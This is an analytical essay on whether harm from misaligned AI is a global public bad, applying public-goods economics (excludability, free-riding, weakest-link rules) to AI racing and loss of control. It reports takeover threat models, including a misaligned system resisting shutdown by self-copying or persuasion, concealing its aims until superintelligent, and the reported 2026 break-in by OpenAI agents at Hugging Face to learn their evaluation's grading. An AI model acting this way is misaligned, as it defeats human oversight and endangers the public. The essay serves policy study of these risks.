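# Whether Harm from Misaligned AI Is Non-Excludable: Public-Goods Theory and the Loss of Control

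## Public goods, public bads and what it means to be excluded

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It ranges from operators being unable, for an afternoon, to switch off a single program to nobody anywhere being able to restrain a system. Most of the concern is about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

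Suppose that a company in one country builds a misaligned AI system and loses control of it. Another country had no part in the project and perhaps took great care with its own AI. If that country can't avoid the harm, then every country has a stake in how careful the others are, and preventing the accident is a bit like cleaning the air, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. If it can avoid the harm, because the damage stops at a border or because a well-prepared government can keep it out, then countries have quite different interests, and some may reasonably leave prevention to others.

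People who write about AI have borrowed the vocabulary of public goods from economics. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-run future of AI, used "friendly AI" to mean superintelligent AI that is safe and that its makers use for the benefit of humanity, and called it a global public good. That is a strong factual claim. It means that nobody could shut a country out of the benefit of safe AI, and that no country could escape the harm if things went wrong.

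### Rival goods and excludable goods

The modern theory starts with the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 defined a "collective consumption good" as one that everybody enjoys in common, so that each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Public Goods*). Economists now call such a good non-rival. Bob can listen to a Bruckner symphony all day without leaving any less of it for Sally, but rice is rival, since she cannot eat a grain that he has eaten.

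Richard Musgrave added excludability to Samuelson's definition in 1959. A good is excludable if someone can prevent particular people from consuming it. A streetlight is not excludable, because if Bob pays for one outside his house, he cannot stop Sally from walking home by its light. A good can be rival or non-rival, and excludable or non-excludable, so there are four kinds of good.

| | Rival | Not rival |
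|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good (food, clothes, a flat) | Club good (a film in a cinema) |
| Not excludable | Common resource (fish stocks) | Public good (national defence, climate change mitigation) |

A public good in the textbook sense is neither rival nor excludable, and it is global when its reach is roughly worldwide. A club good is also non-rival, meaning that members can share it without using it up, but they can exclude outsiders.

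Whether a good is excludable can change with technology, enforcement and law. Radio broadcasts used to be a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology made it possible to exclude listeners. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if locks were very expensive, or if the government stopped prosecuting theft, cars would become non-excludable without any change to the cars themselves. Sometimes only the law prevents exclusion. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of high-seas fisheries, where keeping foreign boats out may be technically feasible but international law does not permit it.

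A sensible definition of excludability has to include cost, so a good counts as excludable when someone can withhold it from particular parties at reasonable cost. This means nobody can determine whether harm from AI is excludable by looking at the AI system alone. Whether a country can avoid harm from an accident abroad may depend just as much on how it has set up its power grid and banks, and on what it spent beforehand.

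### Harms that work like goods

The same analysis applies to harms. A public bad is a harm that no one in its range can escape, and one party suffers no less because another suffers too. The textbook example is air pollution. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* includes public bads in its definition of a public good by allowing people's "enjoyment" to be positive or negative. Preventing a public bad is in turn a public good, and this is what people mean when they call avoiding a loss of control a public good.

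Goods and bads differ in who might do the excluding. The supplier of a good wants to be able to turn away people who haven't paid, whereas the victim of a bad wants to keep the harm away. A harm is excludable when particular parties can escape it at reasonable cost. Some can afford better protection than others, so a rich state may be able to escape a harm that its poor neighbour cannot, and whether that harm counts as a public bad could differ from state to state.

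Few real cases fit entirely in one corner of the grid. In *Book Review*, a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) calls pure public goods quite rare but notes that impure ones tend to have the same problems. An impure public good is partly excludable or partly rival, or it gives its provider a private benefit along with the public one. Mancur Olson's example of partial exclusion is a parade, which is free for everyone who lives in a tall building on the route but costs money for everyone who needs a seat in the stands. Research is an example of the mixed benefit. Rich countries pay for it because they and their companies profit, but some of the knowledge spreads to everyone else. Barrett cites an estimate from 1997 that research spending in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion, almost half of what those countries received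 in official aid that year.

The public-goods framework deals with outcomes that people collectively desire, not with outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. Anomaly argues that Barrett's book confuses the two when it treats the protection of human rights as a global public good, on the ground that people everywhere suffer when they sympathise with the victims of abuse. If the harm to the rest of the world lies in knowing about a massacre, Anomaly replies, then covering up massacres would also be a global public good, perhaps at lower cost. To apply the framework to AI, one must therefore show that every state would in fact lose from a loss of control somewhere in the world, not just that every state *ought* to want to avoid it.

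### Inescapable, unequal, withheld

"Everyone is in the same boat" can mean at least three things, and many arguments about shared catastrophe switch between these meanings.

Non-excludability can mean that nobody can escape a harm. Antibiotic resistance comes close to this. When a country uses antibiotics carelessly, resistant strains develop there and spread to other countries. The World Health Organization concluded in 2002, in a passage that Barrett quotes, that no single nation can protect itself from importing resistant pathogens, however well it contains resistance at home. A country can still reduce its risk, though not eliminate it. For example, stopping tuberculosis from spreading also helps against the drug-resistant kind.

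Harm that nobody can escape usually affects some people more than others. All countries share one atmosphere, so none can escape climate change, but a low-lying island has far more to fear from rising seas than a landlocked country does. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes the same pattern in the thinning of the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters ultraviolet light. The thinning would have been worst near the poles, and people with white skin would have suffered most from it, so the industrial countries had the most to gain from banning the chemicals responsible.

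That inequality affected the bargaining, but it didn't make the ozone layer a club good. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out those chemicals, agreed to compensate developing countries for the extra costs of complying. The treaty also threatened countries that stayed outside it with trade restrictions. Barrett thinks such differences can even make a public good easier to supply, because a country with a lot at stake will pay others to help. Every state still has some reason to prevent a harm that falls unequally, though some have much less than others. But a state that has escaped the harm no longer has a reason based on its own safety.

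The distinction blurs when a country's share of a harm is close to zero, because that country is in practice as well off as one that has escaped. It owes its position to geography, which a government cannot buy. Governments can buy an escape route, so they can be expected to look for one.

Finally, one party may withhold the means of protection from another. Barrett's example is SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, which prevented other countries from defending themselves, and within weeks the disease was spreading around the world. China had no legal duty to report it, since the international rules of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A warning is non-rival, because one country's knowledge of an outbreak takes nothing away from another's, but a government can share it with its friends and withhold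 it from everyone else. It is therefore a club good until somebody publishes it. The infection and the information about it belonged in different boxes of the grid, even though they were part of the same event.

The same could hold for AI. No state might be able to escape a runaway system, but one state could still refuse to tell another how to detect it. Whether "AI safety" is excludable would then depend on whether the term means protection from the harm or knowledge of how to detect the system.

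### Who pays

People have little reason to pay for a public good if they get the benefit whether or not they pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Its total value of 200 exceeds its cost, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally is going to pay, Bob gains 100 by keeping his money and only 25 by contributing. If Sally is not going to pay, Bob gains nothing by keeping his money and loses 50 by buying the station alone. Either way, he does better by keeping his money. Sally reasons identically, so the station is not bought. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by free-riding.

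The test for whether the station is worth building is simple: add up what it is worth to everyone and compare the total with the cost. Many goods come in larger or smaller amounts, and for those the equivalent test is Samuelson's condition. Write MB for the benefit that one party gets from a little more of the good, and MC for the cost of supplying that little more. The efficient amount is the one at which

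MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

The marginal benefits to each country add up because a single unit of a public good serves everyone at once. The benefits of rice don't add up this way, since each grain feeds only one person. A country that decides alone how much to contribute considers only its own marginal benefit. It therefore stops contributing when that benefit equals the cost of another unit, which is too early because the combined benefit to all countries is still greater than the cost.

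Inside a country, the state solves this problem by force, as when it taxes people to pay for national defence. No such authority exists between countries, and the United Nations cannot levy taxes. States must therefore want to keep an agreement or be able to punish each other for breaking it. Barrett's Task Force chapter shows why this gets harder as the number of countries grows. Two countries that share a set of lakes, such as the United States and Canada, can each promise to keep the water clean for as long as the other does. Each can believe the other's threat to stop, because neither has much interest in cleaning up alone. With a hundred and ninety countries, retaliating against one polluter by polluting more mostly hurts the countries that retaliate. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the others were still willing to carry it out.

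Free-riding doesn't always prevent a public good from being provided, though. Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it, even if the others free-ride. In Barrett's notation, if B₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most and C is the cost, the good will probably be provided when B₁ > C. Polio vaccines met this condition. Americans developed them with American money for use in America, and the rest of the world got them as well.

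An example with invented numbers shows how much that inequality matters. Three states face a possible catastrophe, and some measure would cut its probability by one percentage point. Each state's gain is one per cent of what it stands to lose.

| | Loss in a catastrophe | Gain from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Large state | 1,500 | 15 |
| Middle state | 800 | 8 |
| Small state | 200 | 2 |
| All three | 2,500 | 25 |

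If the measure costs 12, the large state pays for it alone and comes out 3 ahead. The other two gain 8 and 2 without paying, which one may call unfair, but the measure still goes ahead.

If the public good costs 20 and the three states would gain 15, 8 and 2 from it, no state will pay for it alone, even though their combined gain is 25. Splitting the cost in proportion to those gains, into shares of 12, 6.4 and 1.6, would leave all three better off. The small state could probably withdraw without ending the deal, since the other two would still gain 23 between them. The deal does need the middle state, because without it the other two would gain only 17, which is less than the cost.

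Now suppose the middle state can spend 3 to shield itself, so that the joint measure adds nothing to its safety. This is self-protection, which reduces one state's share of the harm and leaves the danger to the others unchanged. The middle state would now stay in the joint scheme only if its share of the cost were below 3. The other two would then have to contribute more than 17, which is more than the measure is worth to them. So the middle state buys its shield, the joint measure is no longer worth its cost, and the large and small states face the full risk. The three states' combined gain is still 5, the same as under the joint measure, but all of it now goes to the middle state.

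If the cost had been 12, the shield would have changed nothing, because the large state would have paid anyway. An escape route undermines prevention only where states need each other's money or cooperation. Barrett expects something similar with bioterrorism. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of preventing an attack and cannot count on the others to stop one, so countries are likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

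The large state also cannot be relied on to pay whenever its own benefit exceeds the cost. If the cost falls to 7, both the large state and the middle state gain enough to pay alone, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Anomaly makes this point about defending the Earth against asteroids. Several countries might find this worth funding by themselves, but their leaders would still prefer that another country that can afford it pay instead.

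The eradication of smallpox is the best real example of this. Barrett reports that it saved India about $722 million a year and the United States about $150 million a year, while total international assistance for the programme came to roughly $98 million over about ten years. On those figures, either country could have paid for all of that assistance and earned it back within a year. Barrett also calculates that the programme's benefits exceeded its costs by 459 to 1. Yet voluntary contributions were, in his word, "miserly", and the programme very nearly failed. Showing that a state has enough at stake to pay for something therefore doesn't show that it will.

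### How separate efforts combine

The measure in the example had a single price. Often, though, the good is the joint product of many separate efforts, and the outcome depends heavily on how they combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three rules for combining them. Suppose three states make efforts of x₁ = 8, x₂ = 5 and x₃ = 2.

| Rule | Formula for the level of the good | Level with efforts 8, 5, 2 | If the 2 becomes 3 | If the 8 becomes 9 |
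|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defence of a city to illustrate how individual efforts combine to provide a public good. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of its wall, and that strength is the sum of what the builders put in, the rule is aggregate effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the builder who did the least. If there are several walls, safety may depend only on the highest. The international cases fit these three rules fairly well. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever they happen, a disease isn't eradicated while one country still has it, and one country's discovery of a vaccine is enough for everybody.

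Varian's own subject was computer security, where the parties are programmers and system administrators, but the reasoning carries over. Each party gets some value v if the system holds, and pays c for each unit of its effort x. Its expected payoff is

P(F)·v − c·x,

where F is the combined effort under whichever rule applies and P(F) is the probability that the system holds. When each party chooses its effort alone under aggregate effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost ends up doing all the work and everyone else rides free. The same is true under best shot. Under the weakest link, reliability depends on the party with the *lowest* ratio, because nobody gains by building their stretch of wall higher than the lowest one. There is a further difficulty with the weakest link, which is that many outcomes are stable. If everyone else is building low, building low is the right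 thing to do, and so a group can get stuck well below the height that all of its members would prefer.

One party does everything in Varian's model only because he assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. In Barrett's account of pollution, the first cuts cost almost nothing and later ones get steadily more expensive, so many countries do a little and all of them do too little. Experiments are needed to show how real people behave under the three rules, but the direction of the incentives is clear enough. Under aggregate effort and best shot, the worry is that everyone relies on the keenest party. Under the weakest link, the keenest party can help only by paying for or pushing up the efforts of the least keen.

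In his book, Barrett keeps these three types, calling best shot "single best effort", and adds two more. AI Impacts reproduces his table of all five. One is coordination, the easy kind, where countries need only do the same thing, as with technical standards. For example, Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to avoid collisions with visitors and foreign traffic, and no other country had to force it to switch.

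The other addition is mutual restraint, a public good that states supply by refraining from an act. Barrett's examples include not using, spreading or testing nuclear weapons. Restraint costs no money, so there is no bill to divide and rich states don't need to subsidise poor ones, but it is hard to enforce. Bob and Sally were tempted to save the price of contributing, whereas a state that breaks a mutual restraint usually wants something for itself, such as a weapon or a lead over its rivals, and may be willing to give up a great deal to get it.

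## The case that every state would bear the harm

People who think that no state could escape the harm from a loss of control usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every cognitive task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn the United States against provoking a race "that all humanity could lose". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because losing control of it "threatens the developer and rival alike". They assume this in their formal model of the race, so their results aren't evidence for it.

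The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that reducing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, is a global public good, and that markets may therefore supply too little of it. Reducing the risk of human extinction is a global public good almost by definition. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the political scientist Nathan Sears, who points out that there can be "no states or nations without the continuation of humanity". Whether losing control of an AI system would be a catastrophe of that kind remains an open question.

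### The Venice statement

A group of Chinese and Western scientists applied the term to AI in September 2024, at the third International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science. In a joint statement quoted in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and wrote that the global nature of these risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

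That moves rather quickly from a global risk to a global public good. A risk can be global in the sense that it might strike anywhere, even if some states can shield themselves from it. The scientists also list malicious use alongside loss of control, although a person who misuses AI can often choose the victims.

Their recommendations make sense if the claim is true, because penalties for non-compliance and shared funding are the usual remedies for free-riding. They wanted an international body to ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of precautions, and suggested that states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance, much as the Montreal Protocol provided for trade restrictions against countries that didn't join. They also wanted global funds for independent research on safety and verification, which would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on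 AI research and development.

### The argument in steps

The passage on public goods contains no explanation of why a state couldn't escape. Other writers supply the reasons, and put together they make this argument:

1. A misaligned AI system gains capabilities beyond any state's defences.
2. Its aims do not depend on nationality, so it has no reason to spare any particular country.
3. It acts through networks and supply chains that cross borders, so it can reach every country.
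4. Therefore no state can opt out of the harm.

Rendall and colleagues support the premise about capabilities with the possibility of an "intelligence explosion". AI systems that help with AI research could produce better AI systems, which would help even more, until the gap between AI and people resembled the gap between people and frogs. People probably couldn't switch such a system off. It would have a strong incentive to stop them, because being switched off makes almost any aim harder to achieve, and it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on.

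The premise about aims doesn't require the system to be hostile to anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, without malice towards ants. A system that seeks land and energy for a purpose no human shares has little reason to treat one country's differently from another's.

This premise is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues themselves expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A system trained to favour one country might keep some of that preference after its makers lost control of it. A system that still needed human help might also treat states differently on purpose. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, that such a system could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help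 them take over the world. A government that accepted might do well for a while, but it could not be sure that the system would keep its promise once it no longer needed help.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for AI treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One reason they give for preferring treaties to domestic regulation is that harms from AI "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries", but they don't argue for this claim. They mention the global supply chain for AI hardware only because it means that countries would have to cooperate to check compliance with an agreement. International trade in chips doesn't show that harm would spread across borders, and the internet is a much more plausible route for it.

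### Why the winner of a race would lose too

Some people in American politics want the United States to build superintelligence first because they expect it to give a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman accept this expectation for the sake of argument and use it against racing. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of every other superpower could also overwhelm those of the state that built it, so that state would have no defence if it lost control.

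They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the same expectation makes it more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. Racing makes this worse by drawing researchers from work on control to work on capabilities.

The argument is about the state that builds the system, but it also applies to other states. The builder knows the design and runs the data centres, so it is presumably in the best position to intervene early. If even the builder is helpless, other countries can't expect to do much better. However, the argument assumes that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful. Katzke and Futerman borrow this assumption from the people they are criticising, who have already accepted it if they want to race for world dominance.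 A reader who doubts it can reject the argument.

Even a state that accepts the danger may still build superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control and threatening human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance just as bad as a loss of control. The United States therefore builds superintelligence because it sees building as the smaller risk.

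They argue that both states would do better with an agreement. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the same structure in *Against racing to AGI*, but reach it through a different argument. They argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, "including the likely winner of the race". They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

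One of their reasons is that racing leaves less time to make AI safe. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of AI systems is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it how to make the next one safe. Legislation and diplomacy are also slow, and better AI may not speed them up much. Even a state that solved the alignment problem, and so got its AI to act as intended, would face other dangers. A small group might use the AI to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop the project. Competitive pressure might also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back.

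Some of these dangers do not support the claim that every state would bear the harm. If a dictator uses a well-aligned AI to take over the world, the dictator gains. Racing can be a bad bet for the likely winner even if the damage is very unequal.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in four payoff tables, which can be combined into one. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

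| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | One races alone | The other holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 2 each |
| Plus the risk of catastrophe | 3 each | 4 | 0 | 1 each |
| Plus doubts about a decisive strategic advantage | 3 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |
| Plus the gains from cooperation | 5 each | 3 | 0 | 1 each |

The case for racing is that states face a prisoner's dilemma like Bob and Sally's. A state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0).

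Adding the risk of catastrophe lowers the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1. This doesn't change a state's choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 it would get by holding back while its rival races. Doubts about a decisive strategic advantage lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but in this version racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the gains from cooperation give a state a reason to hold back when its rival does, because holding back then yields 5 and racing yields 3.

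So in these tables the catastrophe isn't what ends the prisoner's dilemma, partly because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs only when both states race. But a state racing alone could lose control too, and if nobody could escape the result, its payoff of 4 and the other state's payoff of 0 should both fall. If the 4 fell below 3, each state would prefer to hold back whenever its rival did, even if a decisive strategic advantage were certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, and that their numbers may therefore understate the case against racing.

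If a rival would race no matter what, most of the danger would exist anyway, and a state that held back would remove only part of it while giving up its chance to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether the state should race in that situation, which they think is unrealistic because holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

### How much rests on overwhelming capability

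The argument depends mostly on the premise that the system's capabilities exceed any state's defences. If that is true, no government can buy protection, and the middle state in the earlier example has no shield to spend its 3 on. Borders would hardly matter either, since a system that can defeat every defence can presumably cross them. The system might still favour one country, but a government would be reckless to rely on this.

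If the premise is false, the others do little to show that every state would bear the harm. An ordinary computer virus crosses borders easily, yet a company with good backups can recover in a day while its neighbour loses everything. A misaligned system that states could resist might do damage in much the same way, with the worst damage in the countries that had prepared least or relied most on their networks. Some states could then escape at reasonable cost. The argument is therefore strong for a worldwide takeover but much weaker for lesser harms.

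Scholars disagree about how likely such overwhelming capability is. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. However, that figure covers systems well short of superintelligence, and a system can seek power without being able to beat every army in the world.

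The view also has an internal tension. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would let one state dominate the rest. AI may improve in small steps, so that rivals would have systems nearly as good, and military strength may continue to depend on large numbers of weapons, which even very capable software can't produce quickly. But these are also reasons to doubt that a runaway AGI could dominate everyone, since it too would face states with AI almost as capable as itself.

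People who hold this view have a partial answer. Rendall and colleagues warn that well-aligned systems may not stay aligned if they have to compete with powerful misaligned ones, so defenders might not be able to rely on their own AI. AI could also gain control without defeating an army if people gradually hand power over to it. Still, anyone who tells governments that AGI won't bring them world domination needs to explain why a misaligned AGI would be more likely to achieve it.

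### Small failures that grow

The main reply is that an unlimited failure may follow a limited one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the risks arise repeatedly. The first AGI might not be misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe, but a later and more powerful one might be. Several smaller disruptions could also weaken a society's ability to respond until the society collapses permanently. Rendall and colleagues think that people could stop a system determined to resist them only before it became superintelligent, and that a misaligned system would have reason to hide its aims until then. They cite the investigations of the 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

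On this account, a country that is unaffected at first by a failure abroad has not escaped the harm. That early period may be the last in which anyone could stop the system.

How much this should worry a distant state depends on how often limited failures become unlimited. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a distant state would lose 2 units from a limited failure and a further 1,000 if the failure became unlimited. If one in twenty does, the state's expected loss from each limited failure is 2 + 50 = 52. Protection against the limited damage would prevent only 2 units of that loss, so the state has almost as much reason as anyone to want the failure prevented. If only one in two thousand becomes unlimited, the expected loss is 2.5, and the same protection removes four-fifths of it.

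Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, and the answer surely differs between kinds of failure. A faulty system that shuts down a power grid and then stops will do no further damage. One that copies itself to computers in other countries to avoid being switched off is much more likely to be the first stage of something worse, so a distant government has good reason to want it stopped even if it hasn't yet done any harm there.

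## The case that states can avoid or capture unequal shares

Few people who write about AI argue outright that a state could escape the harm from a loss of control, so anyone making that case has to assemble it from work on other questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI accidents will mostly hurt the country that allows them, but their purpose is to explain why countries need not race each other. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies can prepare for dangerous AI, but does not address whether one society's preparations help another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls existential risk "non-excludable", then gives a reason why a state might accept it anyway. Any case for excludability drawn from this work is therefore an inference, and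 these writers might not all agree with it.

### Failures that stay local

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, perhaps indefinitely. On their account, people lose control only if capable systems also acquire power, meaning the ability to change the world. They think people can prevent systems from acquiring it. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt this, so they put their hopes in alignment.

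Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand over power slowly. A system has to do well at unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so dangerous faults should show up early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off long before they consider putting it in charge of a factory. Organisations can also audit AI systems, give them only the access they need, and install circuit breakers that stop them when they cross a preset limit. Firms that neglect safety tend to do badly. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

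Companies can often push the harm from poor safety onto other people, which is why they need regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor think countries can't do this so easily. If a country regulates the use of AI badly, the accidents will happen "primarily locally", so it has good reason to regulate better. They compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power, and in many countries the people who would have borne the risk turned against nuclear power.

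If this is right, careful use of AI is mostly a private good, because a country can avoid the accidents a careless country suffers by not making the same mistakes.

That is convincing for a hospital that installs a bad diagnostic system, but it has little bearing on a runaway system. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis and cyberattacks on foreign countries from their discussion of accidents. They concede that a very large company "might take down civilization with it", for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device. They also classify an agent that escapes and copies itself as misalignment rather than an accident. Without these cases, mostly failures that nobody would have called a global public bad remain. Even nuclear power is an awkward example, since the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread fallout over much of Europe.

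Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophe from misalignment is "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in effect, that failures will fall short of what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls strict loss of control. But the likelihood of a catastrophe has no bearing on who would suffer from it. A one-in-a-million disaster that nobody could escape would still be a public bad, even if governments might sensibly ignore it.

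Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar argument. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, think that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They say they have no special knowledge of AI, so their essay is a reason to ask for a detailed path to catastrophe, not evidence that none exists.

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor revisited their argument in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such incidents support their argument in one respect. The agents' behaviour became public while they were "still far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted fiercely even though the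 damage was relatively small. If failures continue to grow gradually, companies and governments will have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is an open question whether companies will change their behaviour.

They also concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to the risks while companies are developing and evaluating a model. The last concession matters most for excludability, because the claim that accidents are local was about AI already in use. Hugging Face had not deployed OpenAI's agents, and no amount of care in its own use of AI would have kept them out, though better cybersecurity might have.

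### What a state can buy

A state that can't rely on failures staying abroad might still pay to keep them out. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages, which helps show what protection the state could buy. Somebody develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, a dangerous use of it follows, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has further consequences. The dangerous use doesn't require a human user, since a system may be running outside anyone's control.

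Policies aimed at the first two stages change what companies build or who can get it. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean reducing harm without changing the capability or its spread. A society can *avoid* harm by making the dangerous use harder or more costly, *defend* itself by making the initial harm less likely or smaller, or *remedy* the harm by limiting its consequences.

Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving away access to its files. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping its employees' contact details private. It can defend itself by teaching them to recognise such emails and by letting very few of them see secret documents. If the criminals get in anyway, fake documents on the company's servers will make the stolen files less useful.

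Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions rely on AI for more and more decisions until people can no longer oversee those decisions. A government could avoid this by forbidding automation in certain roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as it requires trials of new medicines. It could defend against bad decisions by requiring human approval or thorough audits. As a remedy, it could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions.

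Bernardi and colleagues compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, which the OECD estimates receives 27 per cent of climate finance. The comparison suggests that a state can protect itself by adapting, since cutting emissions helps every country while a sea wall protects only the coast behind it. However, not every measure against AI would protect only the country that adopts it. They offer their measures as illustrations, without vouching for them, but one can still ask who would be safer if a single country paid for each.

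| Measure | Type | Who is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the power grid | Remedy | Only the country that pays |
| Limits on AI decisions in a country's own government and companies | Avoid | Mostly the country that sets them |
| Human approval for nuclear launches | Defend | Every country that a mistaken launch could hit |
| Finding and fixing flaws in widely used software | Defend | Everyone who installs the fix |
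| Reports of AI incidents | Remedy | Everyone who receives the reports |
| Research on making AI act as people intend | Defend | Everyone who can use the results |

Backup power is self-protection in the strict sense, and limits on a country's own AI decisions come close. The other measures are impure public goods, because a state might pay for them to protect itself and also make others safer, unless it keeps the results secret. In the earlier example, the middle state's shield did not protect the other two. If it had spent the same 3 on repairing software that all three used, it would also have helped the others somewhat.

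Protecting one country can also leave others worse off. A runaway system looking for computers to run on would presumably turn to the countries with the weakest defences, so one country's defences may divert it to its neighbours. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend releasing capable models openly, partly so that defenders everywhere have them, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. A state that followed their advice in order to protect itself could increase the danger to everyone.

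It is hard to say how much any of this improves safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". The most encouraging precedent is probably the early internet. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Software became more secure, firms got better at installing updates, and some paid outsiders to report flaws, all without governments restricting access to computers.

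Those attackers were human, and the essay is about misuse rather than loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere that the same defences would work against a misaligned system. This seems reasonable if the system attacks in similar ways and the defenders have equally good AI.

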